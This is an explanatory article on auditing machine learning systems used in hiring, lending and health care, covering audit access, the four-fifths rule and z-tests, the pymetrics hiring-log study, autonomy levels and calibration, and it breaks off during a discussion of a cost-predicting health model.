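# Auditing machine learning in hiring, lending and health care, with checks matched to autonomy

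## What an audit of a decision system is and why it is needed

A machine learning system finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, lenders to score credit applicants, and hospitals to select patients for extra care. These are consequential decisions, which give or deny a person a job, credit, health care or something of similar weight. Usually one organisation, the vendor, builds the system and another, the deployer (the employer, lender or hospital), uses it. An audit is a structured check of the system, and of the organisation using it, against a stated standard, with a reported result.

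The standard for an audit can come from the system's developer or from outside. The *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, from the US government's NTIA, distinguishes between checking whether a developer has substantiated its own claims about a system and checking whether the system meets baseline criteria. If a vendor advertises that its tool treats men and women alike, an auditor can test that claim even where no law sets a threshold.

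Most formal definitions also require independence. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) cites the engineering body IEEE's definition of an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, standards, plans and the like. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley et al., 2021) accepts a designated unit inside a large organisation as the auditor, as long as it works apart from the regular chain of command.

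In everyday usage, "audit" has a much looser meaning. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) observes that researchers commonly call any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, lawmakers who write "audit" into a provision may mean anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous independent review. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a literature review, adds that work called an audit often lacks independent oversight. So when a company announces that its hiring tool "passed an audit", readers learn little unless they know who checked the tool, what standard they used, and what they had access to.

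An audit differs from a developer's own testing, which checks whether the product works as designed. A product can pass those tests and still do harm. Raji and colleagues compare this to a power plant that runs reliably but pollutes the river. A CV-screening tool might predict a firm's past hiring choices very accurately and satisfy its engineers, yet carry forward the firm's old preference for men. Most audits include tests, and *Audit Cards* (2025) uses the word "evaluation" only for the test an auditor runs on the model during an audit.

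Routine monitoring also differs from auditing. A deployer watches a system as it runs and counts cases and failures, usually without reaching a verdict. An auditor can take the same figures, compare them with a standard and report the result. The distinction is not sharp, however. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) sorts audits using six categories that NIST, the US standards institute, drew up for monitoring after deployment, and Mökander and colleagues want auditing to be continuous.

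An impact assessment is broader than an audit and considers how a system might affect people. *Examining the Black Box* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2020) says that the system's creators or buyers usually carry out the assessment before using the system, following the model of environmental impact assessments. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes impact assessments as more open-ended than audits. An assessor might ask whether a hospital should rank patients by predicted need at all, whereas an auditor compares the ranking with expectations already written down.

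### Who audits, and what they audit

An organisation can audit its own system. Its staff see more than anyone else, and earlier, but they report to people with an interest in what the audit finds. *Outsider Oversight* gives the example of Google, which dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked their critiques of large language models, a technology that later became central to the company's plans.

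An outside auditor is more independent than an internal one, but is still paid by the company it audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts how the Enron and Wirecard scandals in finance showed the danger of an audit firm depending on a few large customers it fears losing. The market for algorithm audits is younger than the one for financial audits and has weaker rules. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes "opinion shopping", in which companies look for a lenient auditor, so a firm that sets itself strict independence rules risks losing business. The likely result is "audit-washing", a superficial check that distracts from the harm it was supposed to prevent.

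Uninvited outsiders, such as journalists, academics and campaign groups, have no client to please, but they also have no right of access and mostly work from a system's outputs. *Outsider Oversight* notes that their work does not conventionally count as auditing, but credits them with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic bias. Regulators are the only outsiders who can compel a company to hand over records, but they lack staff. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2022, proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission to begin filling the gap.

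An auditor has to choose what to examine. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system outputs for different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine the provider's governance and quality management. An audit can also examine the decision process, which includes the buyer's purpose for the system, the data they feed it, the settings they choose, and what staff do with the result. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that auditors should look at this whole process because problems often begin outside the model.

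The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, when Amazon recommended 99 per cent for public safety work. The ACLU answered that 80 per cent was the default setting. Both were right, and Vecchione and colleagues conclude that an audit is most meaningful when it covers actual conditions of use. An auditor who tested the product only at 99 per cent would have missed how a busy police department was likely to run it.

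### What the auditor may see

Access means what the auditor may see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual names for the three main kinds of access.

- Outputs only, or black-box access: the auditor chooses inputs, submits them and studies what comes back.
- Data and documents, or outside-the-box access: the auditor reads training data, source code, design records, deployment details and the results of internal tests.
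- The model itself, or white-box access: the auditor can inspect the model's internal numbers, search them for weaknesses and retrain the model to see what it is capable of.

An auditor may have several kinds of access at once. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which only lets the auditor submit inputs and see outputs, leaves too much hidden. The auditor can't try every possible input and has to guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, partly on the ground that its results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice.

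Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this dispute experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. They trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups. They then trained a second neural network, the "probe", to act as the auditor and estimate that gap. They varied the probe's size, its number of queries (from 4 to 100), and how deep its access to the model went. More queries and a larger probe improved the estimates more than deeper access did.

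Their next task gave the opposite result. The developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive for catching this, and the layers closest to the input helped most. The models were tiny, with five input features in the task on group gaps, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a commercial CV screener, which is far larger. Still, the results partly reconcile the two camps. An outsider with enough cases can measure a disparity between groups from outputs alone, provided the developer honestly reports the outputs of the system that real applicants face. Defenders of black-box audits assume this honesty, so an audit that relies on it also needs someone to check it.

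### Paired tests and company accounts

Auditing of decision systems has two origins, one of which is the paired test for discrimination. In the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, before civil rights statutes existed, civic groups worked with researchers to document how often people met discrimination, because information was their main means of persuasion. By the 1970s the federal housing department was sponsoring large audits in which matched Black and white testers looked for homes, and the results influenced federal policy.

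Because live testers differ in ways that researchers cannot fully control, researchers gradually switched to written applications. In the best-known study, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements, sending each employer four fictitious CVs under different names. Mökander reports that CVs with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to bring a callback. The method gives strong evidence, but only about a small part of a process. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of over 100 such studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The analysis found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

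Audits of decision systems also descend from the financial audit. Mökander dates its modern history to 1844, when the British Parliament required directors of joint stock companies to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders could not watch the managers who spent their money, so they needed someone to do it for them. When companies computerised their accounts in the 1950s, auditors at first kept working by hand, "around the computer". Companies built controls into the systems themselves only in the 1970s, after a fraud at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new law on corrupt payments. These controls gave auditors reason to examine the systems directly, so the choice between studying a system's outputs and examining its inner workings is decades old.

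The sociologist Michael Power called the financial audit a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes an "expectations gap" in which the public tends to believe that a clean audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although the auditor promises only reasonable assurance. Activists designed the paired test to expose wrongdoing, while companies pay for financial audits to reassure. People who audit algorithms have inherited both motives and often don't say which one they are acting on.

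Computer scientists took up the paired test first. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, ran labelled photographs through face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and found that the products misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women most often. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a repeat of the test about a year later found that all three companies had released versions with smaller disparities. That is a good result for two outsiders working without the companies' invitation, but it came after the products were on the market.

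Raji and colleagues responded to that delay with a 2020 framework in which a company's own employees audit a product before launch. A dedicated team follows the product through development, produces a document at each stage, and can recommend abandoning the product if the risks outweigh the benefits. The team sees intermediate models and training data that companies withhold from outsiders as trade secrets. Raji and colleagues present this internal audit as a complement to outside audits, which can use the team's documents.

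A year later, Mökander and colleagues described ethics-based auditing, in which an auditor checks an organisation's systems and conduct against ethical principles fixed in advance. They combine three examinations that others had usually run separately: why the system makes the decisions it does, what its code contains, and what effects its outputs have. The organisation may choose its own principles, provided they are coherent and it can justify them in public. This choice makes the method usable where no law applies, but it is also the obvious weakness. Mökander and colleagues warn of "ethics shopping", in which a company picks principles to fit what it already does, and an audit against such principles would be easy to pass.

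### Why someone has to look systematically

A person affected by a decision sees only their own result. Suppose a screening tool advances 30 of every 100 men who apply and 20 of every 100 women. (The share of a group that advances is its selection rate.) A rejected woman gets the same e-mail as a rejected man, and it doesn't show that the rates differ. Someone with the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women would see the difference at once. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that a bank's customer likewise cannot see whether the bank's system turns down a disproportionate share of women.

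A rejected applicant may not fare better with another employer, because one vendor's model may screen for many of them. More than 10,000 businesses use the software company Workday's platform to manage job applications, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025). One applicant is suing Workday, alleging that its software blocked him from over 100 jobs before the employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). A federal judge has refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, but no court has yet ruled on whether they are true.

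Software also repeats its errors. A prejudiced recruiter reads a few dozen CVs a day and has colleagues who may judge differently, while a faulty rule applies to every CV that arrives. Chien and colleagues examined 15 US enforcement actions, including one against iTutor, whose recruiting software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60 automatically. The company settled. Another involved the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system for spotting suspected shoplifters produced more than 900 alerts from a single stored image over five days. This repetition also makes faults easier to find, at least for anyone who has the logs.

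The deployer of a decision system often cannot tell when it goes wrong. Cobbe and colleagues list several sources of opacity. Vendors conceal details for commercial reasons, staff lack the training to understand them, and the mathematics of a large model may not correspond to any reasoning a person would recognise. There is also what they call unwitting opacity, which arises when nobody thought to keep a record. An employer that buys a screening tool can easily face all of these at once, and may know little more about why it rejected an applicant than the applicant does.

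A serious objection to audits is that the law already covers the problem. Discrimination in hiring and lending is illegal in the United States whether a person or a program does the discriminating. Federal agencies made that point under the Biden administration in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). If companies are liable for a biased tool, they already have a reason to check it, and a separate system of audits looks like a needless expense. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation made a related argument in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), that policymakers should rely on voluntary frameworks and encourage firms to hire engineers instead of diverting the money to "auditors and lawyers".

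Anti-discrimination law depends on evidence that nobody collects without an audit. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes how a US employment case over unequal outcomes proceeds. The plaintiff must first show a statistical disparity between groups. The employer may then argue that the practice serves a business necessity. If that argument succeeds, the plaintiff must prove that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative that served the same goal without undue hardship. For a machine learning system, this seems to require building a rival model of similar quality. The paper's hypothetical plaintiff cannot afford the computing power, asks for the training data and the model, and is refused both on grounds of trade secrecy. The threat of liability is much weaker if almost nobody can pursue a case to the end.

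Chien and colleagues observe that people cannot challenge a practice they do not know exists. They found that the information did exist in one area, mortgage lending, because US law requires lenders to report data on it. A regulator's researchers used those data to study racial disparities at credit unions, and applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 cited the research. Evidence can also clear a company. After customers complained that the Apple Card gave women worse terms, New York's financial regulator ran a regression analysis on the lending decisions and found no unlawful discrimination.

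Neither example is a full audit, so the reply shows only that somebody must gather evidence about groups of people, not that every deployer should commission an audit. In some markets, a duty to publish data or a regulator with subpoena power might be enough, and cost less. The mortgage example even favours a cheaper remedy of this kind. But few employers or hospitals publish comparable data, and a plaintiff could not learn from published outcomes whether a fairer model was available. The objection is strongest against expensive audits that measure little.

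### Four steps of autonomy

How much checking a system needs depends partly on how far it acts without a person. Mökander and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of degree, from systems that advise an operator who has the final say to systems that act alone. The table divides that range into four levels, using the example of one CV-screening tool that an employer could set up at any of them.

| Level of autonomy | What the tool does with a CV | What the recruiter does |
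|---|---|---|
| Informs | Gives it a score | Reads the CV, takes the score into account and decides |
| Recommends | Proposes an interview or a rejection | Approves or changes the proposal, which has no effect until then |
| Decides with review | Sends the invitation or rejection | Checks every case soon afterwards and can reverse it |
| Decides alone | Sends the invitation or rejection | Checks only a sample and any cases referred by the tool or an applicant |

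These steps simplify published scales, some of which draw finer distinctions. Even if the model were identical in all four rows, an auditor would need different evidence for each. If the tool informs, the auditor needs the recruiter's choices as well as the scores, because the recruiter may ignore a skewed score and it may never affect an applicant. If the tool recommends, the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that the reviewer changes, matters a great deal. If people review decisions after the fact, the speed of correction also matters, because a wrongly rejected applicant may accept another job before the employer corrects the error. If the tool decides alone, any error in a case that nobody samples stands as the employer's decision.

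An auditor has to judge a system's level of autonomy by how people use it, not by the label in the contract. A recruiter with 400 proposals to approve in one morning will probably approve them all, and the tool is then making the decisions alone, even if it officially only recommends.

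## Evidence from hiring records

Screening software logs who applied and what it recommended. If the log also includes each applicant's race or sex, an auditor can compare selection rates across groups. The log covers decisions about real people, so the auditor avoids the guesswork of black-box testing. But the comparison requires this demographic information, and many applicants leave questions about race and sex blank.

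### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

In the United States the usual standard comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. For decades the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, used them to judge hiring tests. Write $s_g$ for the selection rate of group $g$ and $s_h$ for that of the most selected group. The impact ratio is

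$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_h}$$

A ratio of selection rates below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim (2026) give the example of an employer that selects 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or 0.74, so the employer fails.

A low ratio can also be bad luck. Take again a tool that advances 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. Its ratio is 0.67, but with so few people a gap of that size would turn up about one time in ten even if the tool treated men and women alike. Auditors therefore add a two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap between two rates by the gap that chance would typically produce. With $n_g$ and $n_h$ applicants in the two groups,

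$$p = \frac{n_g s_g + n_h s_h}{n_g + n_h} \qquad d = \sqrt{p\,(1-p)\,\frac{n_g + n_h}{n_g\,n_h}} \qquad z = \frac{s_h - s_g}{d}$$

Here $p$ is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and $d$ is the typical size of a chance gap. By convention, a $z$ of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about one time in 20. At the same selection rates, the tool above has a $z$ of 1.6 with 100 men and 100 women, and 5.2 with 1,000 of each. Adverse impact requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a $z$ of at least 1.96.

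The ratio can hide a large difference in rejection rates. A tool that passes 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another has a ratio of 0.92, which easily satisfies the rule, yet it rejects members of the second group five times as often. An employer that fails the rule has not necessarily broken the law, although a finding of adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation. Raghavan and Kim observe that computer scientists and practitioners nevertheless often treat the rule as a measure of compliance with discrimination law.

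### How pooling changes the answer

Before using either formula, an auditor has to decide which applicants to count together, and this decision can reverse the result. Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs, each with 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, against A | 2.8 |
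| Job 2 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67, against B | 2.8 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

For job 1, $p$ is 0.5 and $d$ is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 200/10{,}000}$, or about 0.071. The gap of 0.20 divided by 0.071 gives 2.8. Both jobs show adverse impact, against group A in job 1, even though the pooled figures for the two groups are equal.

Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that does not exist within any one of them. Suppose an employer selects 20 per cent of applicants from each group for job 1 and 60 per cent for job 2. If 80 people from group A apply for job 1 and 20 for job 2, and group B does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 28 per cent for group A and 52 per cent for group B, a ratio of 0.54. A vendor may therefore have its own reasons to want figures for each position.

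### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of audit, using records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for large employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Earlier researchers had mostly studied one employer at a time, or had sent in invented applications and tracked the replies.

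Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores each new applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58.2 per cent of a position's applicants.

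Formally, the system only makes recommendations, and the employer decides. But the average position drew 2,404 applications, far more than a hiring manager can read, and Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. They did not observe how often recruiters overruled the model. Earlier work they cite, on hiring with fewer applications, found that recruiters short-listed people from the bottom half of a ranking 18 to 31 per cent of the time, so the assumption fits mass hiring better than small searches.

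The researchers got the data from pymetrics under a contract, which the paper reprints. The company had 30 days to review a draft and could remove confidential information, but it could not edit or veto the research. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems and have the publication document its efforts. The researchers' access ended at the end of 2025. The contract barred them from sharing the data and required them to delete their copy, so another team cannot simply rerun the analysis. Bana, one of the five researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that to their knowledge no other independent team had ever had such access.

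That access depended on one company's goodwill, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their results may discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access, like the one the European Union's Digital Services Act created for data held by very large online platforms.

### Results for each position

With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 of the highest, so the vendor as a whole passes the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues then applied both conditions separately to each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

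| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The counts include a correction for testing many positions at once. Without it, the figure for Black applicants would be 136 positions instead of 82. Differences between men and women were much smaller. The models had adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

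30.70 per cent of Black and 18.53 per cent of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group. If the models had recommended them for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have gone forward. The number is larger for Asian candidates because pymetrics received many more applications from them.

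The 25.87 per cent is the share of Black candidates' applications that went to positions where the model screened out Black candidates at a disproportionate rate. Many of those applications succeeded. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, warns its members that the figure does not mean a quarter of Black applicants suffered discrimination. Even the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), misstates it as a share of applicants.

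A tenth of positions account for a quarter of applications partly because some positions attract far more people than others. The definition of adverse impact also contributes because it depends on statistical significance. A given gap reaches significance more easily among thousands of applicants than among 50, so equally skewed models for small positions may have gone unnoticed.

About 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low because they could not count affected people who left the question blank or test positions where too few people answered it. The analysis of Black applicants excluded more than half of the 1,746 positions for lack of data. Their reasoning about the totals is convincing, but the rates are less certain because people who state their race may perform differently in the games from people who don't, and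 this cannot be checked from the log.

The setting also makes a US standard harder to apply. Only 16 per cent of applicants reported living in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city in the data was London. Bana told Smith that some positions in the earlier research on pymetrics were overseas and may have fallen outside US employment law. The same caution applies to the new study, whose figures measure how often the models failed a US test but not how often US employers were exposed to lawsuits.

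The models don't receive a candidate's name, race or sex, so the disparities must come through the games. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. One game measures risk-taking by having players pump up balloons, and people who have experienced poverty may play it more carefully. The training data could also matter, since each model learns from a client's current staff, who may not be diverse. Bana says the study contains no causal evidence for these explanations.

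Before releasing a model, pymetrics checks it against the four-fifths rule and retrains it if necessary. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues examined this process in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (2021). But a model can pass the check on one set of people and fail it on later applicants, which is a good reason to look at the log as well.

### Should an auditor pool positions or separate them?

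Researchers at pymetrics had already published an analysis of about 400,000 candidates for 60 jobs at 26 employers. It gave summary impact ratios of 0.93 for Black against white candidates and 0.97 for Hispanic against white candidates. Bommasani and colleagues object to reporting one figure for many jobs, though they do not dispute the arithmetic and their own pooled figures agree with the analysis's conclusion.

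Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026) for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*. Marketplace could not reach pymetrics for *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* (2026) either. The closest thing to a defence is Harver's older *Summary of Bias Audit Results*, which reports that the audit firm BABL AI found nearly equal chances of advancing for men and women and for candidates of different races. Harver commissioned that audit to comply with New York City's law on hiring tools. Bommasani and colleagues read the city's guidance as calling for vendors to merge data from all their clients.

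One reason to analyze positions separately is that the guidelines, as Bommasani and colleagues read them, assess adverse impact job by job. The guidelines were meant to identify an employer that discriminates, and no employer is responsible for the combined output of 156 companies. Bommasani and colleagues also imagine a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Its overall recommendation rates for men and women could be identical even though the system would be unfair.

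In the pooled data, the rate for Black applicants was almost six percentage points below the rate for white applicants, and with more than 150,000 applications from Black candidates, chance cannot explain the gap. Unlike in the doctors example, disparities in opposite directions did not cancel out to give equal pooled rates. The models had adverse impact against white applicants in only four positions. Pooling diluted the disparity by mixing positions with severe gaps into a much larger number with small ones, which brought the average ratio above 0.8. Sorting the positions into broad occupations diluted it almost as much. The combined ratio fell below the threshold only in architecture and engineering, where there were eight positions to test for Black applicants and ten for Asian applicants.

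Pooling is still useful for checking whether a group does worse with a vendor's products overall. It may also be the only option for positions with few applicants. An employer that hires six people a year for a role will have too few applicants for a test, but could learn more by combining similar roles or several years of records. Bommasani and colleagues allow for this and want the method to depend on whether the records cover one position, several positions at one employer, or many employers.

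Their reading of the guidance is better, though. Employers use a screening tool to fill particular jobs, and they can learn almost nothing about those jobs from a vendor-wide average. Bommasani therefore advises vendors to measure adverse impact for each model, and employers to ask for the results before buying.

The guidelines may not matter for much longer, at least at the EEOC, which enforced them. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. In announcing the opinion, the Justice Department said that the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination, because an employer could be liable for unequal results whatever its intent. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2 to 1 to approve a final rule rescinding the guidelines,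 according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026).

TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) points out that employers can still be liable for unequal results under Title VII itself. The National Law Review quotes the EEOC's statement that rescinding the guidelines would not affect how other agencies use them. An auditor can also keep using 0.8 as a stated standard without any agency's approval.

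The supply of data may be harmed more. On the same day, the commission voted to stop collecting large companies' annual reports on the race and sex of their workers, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those reports never covered applicants, but investigators often looked at them first when deciding which employers to examine.

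### Rejection by every employer that uses the vendor

When many employers buy from one vendor, the log can also show whether the same people fail everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues compared what happened to people who applied several times with what would happen if each decision were independent of the others. For someone who applies to $k$ positions with selection rates $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the chance of getting no recommendation at all would then be

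$$P_0 = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

If each position independently rejected the average 41.8 per cent of its applicants, about 3 per cent of people who applied to four positions would get no recommendation. The researchers calculated their independent baseline from each position's actual rejection rate instead of the average, and the share of people with no recommendation was above it at every number of applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4 per cent got none.

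The second figure, which has attracted attention, rests on very few people. Only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions, so 4 per cent is about 20 of them. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 applicants, of whom about 3,600 got nothing. Most people in the data, 84 per cent, applied only once and could not have had this experience.

In some cases the cause was a shared model. Different employers shared 42 of the models, and a person who applied to two employers with the same model received the same score from both. Few applicants did so, however. More often, different models scored the same gameplay data. Pymetrics keeps a person's gameplay and reuses it for any application within 330 days, so one poor session can affect several applications.

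Any competent screening process produces some agreement, because several employers should notice when one applicant is stronger than another. The independent baseline does not account for this. To address the problem, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a field experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found that rejections there matched the baseline closely. But the experimenters had written the CVs to be equally appealing, so employers had few strong and weak candidates to agree about. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of real differences between people, and Bommasani and colleagues concede that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

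The researchers also simulated what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere, which was possible because a model, unlike a recruiter, always gives the same output for the same input. They drew 1,000 applicants at random, had pymetrics run them through 495 models, and obtained complete results for 939. Each of these people got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so nobody in this group was rejected by all of them.

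Because no one would apply for all 495 jobs, which span several countries and years, the researchers also ran a more realistic version of the analysis. They drew each person's applications only from models that shared an applicant with the ones that person had actually faced, an average of 145 models per person. A person had to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The sceptic's objection still partly holds, since someone recommended by only 52 models may suit fewer jobs than someone recommended by 400. But when employers share a vendor, ten rejections may be much closer to one opinion than to the ten separate opinions an applicant would naturally assume.

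### What a log of recommendations leaves out

A recommendation from pymetrics only puts the applicant in the pool that recruiters consider, and the log ends at that point. Recruiters could have narrowed or widened the racial gap when they chose whom to interview. Not being recommended tells us more about an applicant's final outcome than being recommended does, because an applicant whom the model did not recommend probably went no further, while a recommended one still had most of the process ahead.

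Bommasani and colleagues also did not test whether the scores predict performance at work. An employer's response to a disparity should depend on this. The employer has a business reason to keep a model that accurately identifies good warehouse managers, but if the scores predict nothing, the employer is turning away Black and Asian applicants for no benefit. The selection rates could be identical in both cases. The researchers also did not know whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model at similar cost.

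They also had no earlier hiring method to compare the models with. Stanford HAI's summary states that the tools "increase racial bias", but showing this would require a record of how the same employers would otherwise have chosen. The researchers at pymetrics had argued that models should be compared with the standardised tests employers already used, many of which had large racial disparities. A model with an impact ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule but could still be an improvement on such a test.

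And the findings come from one vendor with an unusual product. A system that reads CVs uses different information and may have different faults.

Bana advises employers to let a random group of applicants through the first stage whatever their scores and see how they perform, which would fill the most important of these gaps. Otherwise, an employer learns only how its recommended applicants perform, and not how the people it turned away would have done, some of whom might have been better. Bana also suggests repeating this from time to time, because the work changes while the model probably stays the same.

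## Evidence from health and lending outcomes

Hospital and lender records eventually show who fell ill and who repaid, information the pymetrics log lacks. In an outcome audit, the auditor compares these results with the system's predictions. Unlike selection rates alone, this comparison can show whether a gap between groups reflects a real difference in risk or a model error. But the recorded outcome may be the wrong one to check, and some people have no recorded outcome.

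### Calibration and two kinds of error

Suppose a hospital's model predicts the risk of a complication for each of 1,000 patients and flags the 200 at highest risk. A month later, an auditor looks up what happened to them.

| | Patients | Average predicted risk | Fell ill | Stayed well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 5% | 40 | 760 |

The 140 flagged patients who stayed well are false positives, and the 40 unflagged patients who fell ill are false negatives. The model caught 60 of the 100 people who fell ill, a sensitivity of 60 per cent. It left 760 of the 900 healthy people unflagged, a specificity of 84 per cent. Only 60 of its 200 flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 30 per cent, and this is the figure that nurses who answer the alerts will mostly notice.

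Calibration is the match between predicted and observed risk. This model is well calibrated, since 30 per cent of the flagged patients and 5 per cent of the others fell ill, as predicted. But a good average can hide opposite errors. If the flagged patients were 100 men and 100 women, and 40 of the men but only 20 of the women fell ill, a prediction of 30 per cent would be too low for the men and too high for the women. Auditors therefore compare groups at the same score. Write $R$ for the score and $Y$ for the outcome. Groups $A$ and $B$ pass the comparison if, at every score $r$,

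$$E[Y \mid R=r, A] = E[Y \mid R=r, B]$$

where $E$ means the average. A model can pass this test and still make false positives more often in one group than the other, because fairness measures can conflict. The result also depends on which outcome the auditor uses for $Y$.

### A health model that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial models to choose candidates. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

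*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used model at a large academic hospital, using its scores, its inputs and the later medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

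The researchers first compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The same score therefore corresponded to worse health in Black patients, even though the model did not use race as an input.

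The explanation was the target the developer had trained the model to predict. The hospital wanted to find people with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much their care would cost the following year. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including problems with transport, work and childcare that keep poorer patients away from clinics, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' biases. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

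An auditor who used the model's own target, cost, for $Y$ would have correctly reported that the model was well calibrated for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The fault appears only when the auditor uses a measure of health instead of cost.

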